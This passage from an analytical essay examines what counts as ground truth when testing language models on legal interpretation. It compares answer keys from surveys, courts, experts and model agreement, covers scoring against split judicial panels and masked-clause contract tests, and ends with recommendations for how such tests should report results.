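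Liao and colleagues trained one judge, Gemma 4, to make its verdict on the whole list match its separate verdicts, which lowered its contradiction rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. They say that training the separate verdicts to match the whole-list verdict would be equally valid. Either method would make the judge more consistent, but the two could lead to opposite conclusions about the melatonin advice, so consistency can't show which is right.

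### Agreement without an answer key

He and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with human readings. The seven people compared old and new wordings, but did not decide whether a response complied with a rule. The study therefore can't show whether the models apply the rules as ordinary people would, or as Anthropic intended. The researchers acknowledge that a rule rewritten for consistency may no longer do what its author wanted. In *At the boundary*, an editorial introducing the study's journal version, Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) ask how to refine rules without settling for "merely consistency".

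Greater agreement is still useful because it makes a rule's application more predictable, so a developer can switch judges without changing what the chatbot learns. But entropy is just as low when every judge makes the same mistake. If a response contains a subtle falsehood that all five judges miss, they will unanimously find that it complies with Rule 7, which prohibits inaccurate content. Models trained on similar text may well share such mistakes, and on the American appeals cases they agreed with one another far more than with the courts.

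Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If a rule has a correct reading and two judges give opposite answers, one of them must be wrong, so the developer knows to examine that case. However, the fault may lie with a judge rather than the rule, and it would be a mistake to rewrite a clear rule because a weak model misread it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) discusses evidence that annotators disagree even when all the relevant principles favor the same answer, and attributes this to misreading or ignoring the text.

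A company can ask the people who wrote a rule what they meant, which courts rarely can. Anthropic's drafters could label a few hundred conversations with the verdicts they intended before any model judges them. They would need a third option besides "yes" and "no" for cases where they never meant the rule to apply, as they might well say of Rule 3 and pancakes.

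## How the ground truths compare

Anthropic can ask its own drafters what a rule means, but most testers have to find their standard of correctness somewhere else. The nine tests covered so far found it in these places:

| Text | Source of ground truth | Treatment of disagreement | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench's contract clauses and company policies | Labels from lawyers and earlier datasets | Excludes contested questions | The model can answer direct questions about short English clauses |
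| SARA's edited tax law, and statutes made of nonsense words | Answers that follow logically from the rules | Edits the uncertainty out | The model can apply clear rules to complete facts |
| The single word "vehicle" | A survey of about 70 people | Keeps the percentages | The model can predict how people use the word outside any rule |
| 138 insurance claims in nine wordings | The model's own other answers, and about 30 people per claim | Keeps the share of people | The model's reading survives rewording and resembles the public's |
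| 500 divided US appeals | The majority on a panel of three judges | Ignores the dissent | The model tends to side with the courts, through judgment or memory |
| European human-rights cases | The outcome and the judges' votes | Keeps the vote shares | The model can predict this court and how evenly its judges divide |
| Passages from court decisions | Lawyers' labels | Settles disputes by vote, discussion or a third lawyer | The model labels passages as that team would |
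| Thai bar exam essays | Marks from three examiners | Keeps all three marks | The model grades like most of these examiners |
| 56 rules for a chatbot | Agreement among five models | Measures it, then tries to reduce it | Different models will apply the rule in the same way |

LegalBench and SARA use answers fixed by their designers. The vehicle and insurance surveys use readers' responses, and the American and European cases use institutional outcomes. The labelled passages and the Thai essays depend on expert judgment. The chatbot rules depend on agreement among models, while the nine wordings test whether one model's answers are consistent.

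Every entry in the last column is a claim about the source of the answers, and is also a claim about what a text means only if the law treats that source as the standard. For example, a survey of ordinary speakers is good evidence when a court wants ordinary meaning, but poor evidence of what the Seventh Circuit has held.

### Three answer keys for 180 cases

The best evidence on how often these sources conflict comes from a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researcher published his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) tested whether courts that claim to follow a text's plain meaning reach the reading that most people would give it. Critics have long suspected that they don't. Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that for almost every canon a judge can cite, an equally applicable canon supports the opposite result, which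 would let judges present any outcome as the text's plain meaning.

Martínez built 180 questions from real cases in which a court claimed to follow the text and preferred one interpretive tool to another. In 140 of them, the court chose between two opposing canons. The other 40 relied on dictionaries or judicial authority.

One question came from a 1938 Virginia case about a law against letting certain animals run loose on enclosed land. The law listed horses, mules, cattle, hogs, sheep and goats, and participants had to decide whether it also covered turkeys. The court had ruled that it did not, relying on the canon that listing some things excludes others.

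The final sample had 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 laypeople. Each person answered eight questions, so each case had answers from about 105 lawyers and 200 laypeople. Martínez screened participants by asking whether a rule against vehicles in a park allows large vehicles, and he excluded anyone who answered incorrectly.

On average, 75% of laypeople and 77% of lawyers chose the more popular reading of a text. That is far from the even split that Llewellyn's argument suggests, but it leaves about a quarter of readers on the other side in cases where a court had called the meaning plain. The courts and the two groups of readers agreed as follows:

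| Answers compared | Cases with the same answer, of 180 |
|---|---|
| Majority of lawyers and majority of laypeople | 146 (81%) |
| Court and majority of lawyers | 143 (79%) |
| Court and majority of laypeople | 139 (77%) |

The court, the laypeople and the lawyers did not all agree in 56 cases, assuming no majority vote was tied. The table contains 34 + 37 + 41 = 112 mismatches, and each of these cases accounts for two of them, because with only two possible answers, one of the three must differ from the other two. The court was alone in 22 cases, the laypeople in 19 and the lawyers in 15.

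A benchmark built from these cases could therefore use any of three defensible answer keys, which would conflict on almost a third of the items. A model that reproduced every court ruling would score 100% on the key based on those rulings and 77% on the key from laypeople.

The conflicts were concentrated in certain canons. One of them, *ejusdem generis*, limits a general word at the end of a list to things like those listed. On average, only 39% of laypeople and 45% of lawyers agreed with the result when courts relied on this canon, compared with 87% and 80% when courts declined to apply it. A test drawn mainly from rulings that applied it would have gold labels that most readers reject.

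Lawyers were also poor at predicting how laypeople read a text. When laypeople clearly favored one reading, individual lawyers correctly predicted it only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4. Guesses from a panel of lawyers are therefore a poor ground truth for ordinary meaning.

Martínez concludes that judges who cite plain meaning are usually making a sincere, if imperfect, attempt to find it. The agreement rates fit that conclusion, but they would also fit judges who cite plain meaning only when it favors the side they prefer. To test this, Martínez had a language model rate the political leaning of the outcomes, and found no significant link between those ratings and the judges' own politics. This result makes political strategy less likely but does not rule out other motives, such as sympathy for an injured plaintiff.

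The sample also excludes cases in which the court called the text ambiguous, and readers may well disagree more about those. Martínez cautions that agreement among readers does not settle which reading a judge should adopt, because how much weight plain meaning deserves is partly a question of values.

### Scoring a forecast against a 2–1 split

When the people whose answers make up the answer key disagree, evaluators can score a model against the majority answer or against the share of people who gave each answer. This choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

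Suppose three judges hear a dispute over whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, and two of them say yes. A model that answers "yes" agrees with a randomly drawn judge two times in three, and no single yes-or-no answer can do better. If the model gives a probability instead, the tester can use cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to answers that judges actually gave:

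cross-entropy = −[(2/3) × ln(p) + (1/3) × ln(1 − p)]

Here *p* is the model's probability for the majority's answer, and a lower result is better. To score against the court's ruling alone, the formula shrinks to −ln(*p*). Four forecasts compare like this:

| Probability for the majority's answer | Scored as right or wrong | Penalty against the ruling | Penalty against the split |
|---|---|---|---|
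| 0.95 | Right | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 0.67 | Right | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.33 | Wrong | 1.11 | 0.87 |

The forecasts of 0.95 and 0.67 have the same accuracy. The forecast of 0.95 is clearly better when scored against the ruling, but it is the worst of the four when scored against the judges' split. It does worse than even the forecast that leaned toward the dissent, because it gave only a 5% chance to an answer that one judge in three chose. The forecast of 0.67 has almost the lowest penalty possible against the split.

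Matching the split among readers is the right goal when their disagreement matters. Chief Justice Roberts's imaginary poll of 100 English speakers is one example. Another is an insurance dispute in which a court must first decide whether a clause is unclear, because courts often read unclear exclusions against the insurer. A model that estimates 95% agreement when readers are divided two to one would mislead the court about whether the clause is clear.

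A client deciding whether to settle needs to know the chance of winning. If each judge independently had a two-thirds chance of voting yes, a panel of three would rule yes 74% of the time. The best forecast would then be 0.74 for the ruling and 0.67 for a single judge's vote.

Three votes are also weak evidence of how judges in general would divide. If 90% of a court's judges favored "yes", a panel of three would still split 2–1 in that direction about 24% of the time. A model that answered 0.90 would be marked down on those split cases even though it was right about the court. These sampling errors average out over many cases only if the test also includes unanimous panels, and the set of 500 American appeals does not include them.

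Even if a model accurately predicts how readers will split, the court still has to decide whether the insurer must cover the contractor's claim, and the judge has to give reasons that the losing side can appeal. A two-thirds majority of readers may be one of those reasons, but it cannot settle the case by itself unless the law already makes the majority's understanding decisive.

### The missing external benchmark

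In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein ask how anyone could know that a model's interpretations are correct, however consistent they are. This objection applies to every row of the opening table. They imagine a study that tries to measure the surface temperature of the sun by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. Even with an enormous sample and perfectly repeatable results, the study would show only what those people believe about the sun.

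Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that calibrating a model requires an external benchmark, a set of answers known to be right on independent grounds. Some tasks have one. A programmer, for example, can run code to see whether it works. But in a passage quoted in *Generative Gap Filling*, they write that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning." If they are right, a model that matches survey answers or court decisions has been shown only to predict them. The match doesn't show that the model reads the law correctly, unless someone has first shown that those answers or decisions are correct.

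This is right as a warning about what scores mean, but the comparison with the sun is less convincing for ordinary meaning. The ordinary meaning of "vehicle" depends on how people use the word, whereas the sun's temperature doesn't depend on what people believe about it. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein themselves want a model's predictions to match the linguistic judgments of the relevant community. Once a court has chosen that community, a good survey measures those judgments at least in part.

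### Hiding a clause the parties wrote

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose earlier work was one of the targets of that critique, have since looked for a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For *Generative Gap Filling*, they removed a negotiated clause from real, signed contracts, asked readers to predict what it provided, and used the actual clause as the answer key.

One contract was between a rapper and a talent agency that had arranged a concert. In the researchers' scenario, the rapper slips, gets hurt and cancels the show. Readers saw the contract without the crucial clause and chose one of four answers to the question of whether the agency still gets its commission. That clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency's gross negligence caused the cancellation, so the correct answer was that it gets the full amount.

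The other two contracts concerned a law firm's fee and the supply of plastic bottles. All three came from court files behind a paywall, so they are less likely to have been in the models' training data. The human readers were 465 laypeople, 77 law students and 48 lawyers and judges. Six models from different companies were run 20 times each.

| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
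| Laypeople | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Models | 88% |
| Models without the contract | 68% |
| Models with a contract rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |

The models' accuracy fell from 88% to 68% when they were given only the contract's title, the scenario and the four options (fifth row). Of the 63 points by which they beat guessing, 43 therefore came without the contract's text, presumably from knowing what such contracts usually provide or from spotting the most likely option. Arbel and Hoffman similarly attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations and one third to the contract's own language. In the rapper's case, accuracy without the contract fell almost to chance. On the other two contracts, withholding the text did not lower accuracy.

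A larger test used 119 commercial contracts from US securities filings, and the six models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time. Two of the models had finished training before 112 of those contracts were filed, and they did as well on these as on the full set, so memorised documents don't explain the result. The models were right 94% of the time when the clause followed the normal market or legal rule, but only 60% of the time when it departed from that rule. A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, and the researchers treat the figures as suggestive. All six models missed the same five clauses, including one that let a license holder pass its rights on to anybody without asking the licensor.

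Those unusual clauses are the ones a court would most need help with. In another experiment, with 145 agreements and yes-or-no questions about who should win, giving the models the contract raised their accuracy on the hardest disputes from 26% to 49%, still slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison is also exploratory, because the researchers identified the hard disputes after the fact, by checking which ones other models got wrong.

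Even when the wording of a hidden clause is certain, someone has to decide which answer option captures it best. The bottle contract let the manufacturer charge for stock it held because of an order or forecast if the stock became obsolete or if the manufacturer had held it for more than three months. In the scenario, the buyer forecast extra demand, and the manufacturer kept the bottles for several months. Two of the four options said that the buyer had to pay, one because of the forecast and the other because of the long storage. The researchers scored only the forecast option as correct, though they admit that the storage option is tempting.

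The study does answer the claim that no experiment could ever test an interpretive method. It is broadly accepted in American contract law that courts should give effect to what the parties intended, and a clause that both sides signed is excellent evidence of that. But the study only tests how well readers predict an existing term they can't see. Most of the disputes in the tests above are about visible words, such as "landscaping" or "accessory", and hiding a clause does not show which of two readings of such a word is right.

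Real gaps may also differ from manufactured ones. Parties sometimes leave a point out because they could not agree on it, and then there is no hidden answer to recover. Arbel and Hoffman accept this limit. They suspect their method can handle most live contract disputes, but describe that as a guess.

### Whether masking would work for statutes

*Generative Gap Filling* mentions statutes as a possible further use of its method. The Virginia law about roaming animals shows why the method would be hard to apply to them.

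Suppose a tester hides the word "goat", so that the rule shown to the model covers only "any horse, mule, cattle, hog, or sheep", and asks whether an owner may let a goat roam. The gold label is that the owner may not, because the enacted text includes goats. A model could reach that answer by inferring that a legislature worried about sheep was probably worried about goats. But a model that applied the canon the Virginia court used on the turkey would conclude that goats may roam because they are not on the list, and it would be marked wrong.

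The masking test treats every silence as a place where a word has been removed. Courts often approach gaps in contracts this way, because their job is to work out what the parties would have said. But many judges treat an omission from a statute as part of the law. Textualists think predicting what the legislature probably had in mind is the wrong task, even when the prediction is accurate. Purposivists would find the test more useful, but its score would then depend on a theory of interpretation that not all courts share.

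Legislation also has many more authors than a contract. A missing exception may reflect a compromise needed to get enough votes, which resembles the deliberate silence that Arbel and Hoffman exclude from their claim. Statutes are public and widely copied, so a tester would need laws enacted after the model's training ended.

Masking could still test a more modest skill, such as whether a model can use the surrounding provisions of a new statute to predict its hidden penalty for a violation. Success would be evidence that the model reads statutes as connected wholes, as a good interpreter must, but not that it can interpret a term such as "vehicle".

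### One confident answer in place of many readers

On some questions, it can be a mistake for a model to pick a single reading at all. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a word has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. The term covers both words with several distinct senses, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical or emotional harm, and words with fuzzy boundaries, such as "tall".

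One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to comply with a 2023 ban on library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book. A librarian unsure about a novel might have asked a colleague what the law was meant to cover, and parents could have challenged the answer. A chatbot's list doesn't show which books were close calls.

People and institutions also often settle the meaning of ambiguous words, and courts have to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because they are cheap enough to do this on a huge scale, users tend to treat their polished answers as final, and nobody can appeal those answers. They also warn that a model's reading can become entrenched when others reuse its output, for instance as the ground truth in a new benchmark. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often any of this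 happens.

When Martínez asked a model the same yes-or-no question 100 times, it gave the same answer more than 95% of the time on average, even at the highest temperature setting. The people in his study split about three to one, so 100 replies from one model are a poor substitute for 100 readers.

Individual people were also confident in their own readings. Laypeople were 87% sure on average and lawyers 89%, and those who chose the less popular reading also tended to be very sure. Individual readers therefore missed much of the ambiguity, which appeared only when Martínez compared many of them. Confident models resemble confident lawyers in this respect. The danger is that thousands of people will consult the same model, while a court or a client who consults several lawyers has a decent chance of hearing the other reading.

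Test formats cause some of the problem, because yes-or-no scoring rewards definite answers even when the model is uncertain. Martínez's models estimated the spread of human answers far more accurately when he asked them directly for a probability, and more accurately still when the prompt included examples of how people had split on similar questions.

### What a test should report

A test can't remove these conflicts, but it can tell readers which choices produced the score. The entries below, with invented figures, show what that might look like for the trampoline question:

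| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal standard | How an ordinary policyholder would understand "landscaping" in this policy |
| Source of the label | 200 laypeople who read the clause and the facts |
| Spread of human answers | 58% covered, 42% not covered |
| Model's answer | Covered, with a forecast that 80% of people would agree |
| Stability | The same answer in 19 of 20 identical queries and 7 of 9 rewordings |
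| Type of item | Contested |

The legal standard should come first because it determines which source of labels makes sense. The 200 laypeople, for example, would be the wrong source for predicting how a particular court would rule. Stating the standard also lets readers who favor a different theory of interpretation see that the score doesn't measure what they want to know.

The spread of human answers shows how much a wrong answer should count. Missing a label that 98% of readers chose is an error, but missing one that 58% chose may be a defensible reading, and in that case the forecast of 80% is the clearer mistake. Reports that use expert labels can show the same kind of spread by publishing each expert's original answer next to the final one. The report should also cover stability, because a model that changes its answer when the question is repeated or reworded has no single reading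 to score.

Finally, testers should report results for clear and contested items separately. In the 180 plain-meaning cases, GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople in 140, or 78%. It matched 131 of the 157 cases where laypeople clearly favored one reading, or 83%, but only nine of the other 23, or 39%. With so few cases, 39% is consistent with chance, which is to be expected when there is barely a majority to match. The combined figure of 78% understates how well GPT-4 did on the clear cases and gives almost no information about the contested ones.

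The tester should sort the items by how people answered, before seeing the model's results. If the items were sorted by what models got wrong, the contested ones would be hard for models by definition. The test should also keep the clear items, such as whether a car counts as a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from a park. A model that gave 60% for every question would seem reasonable on the contested items but would be far too unsure about the clear ones.
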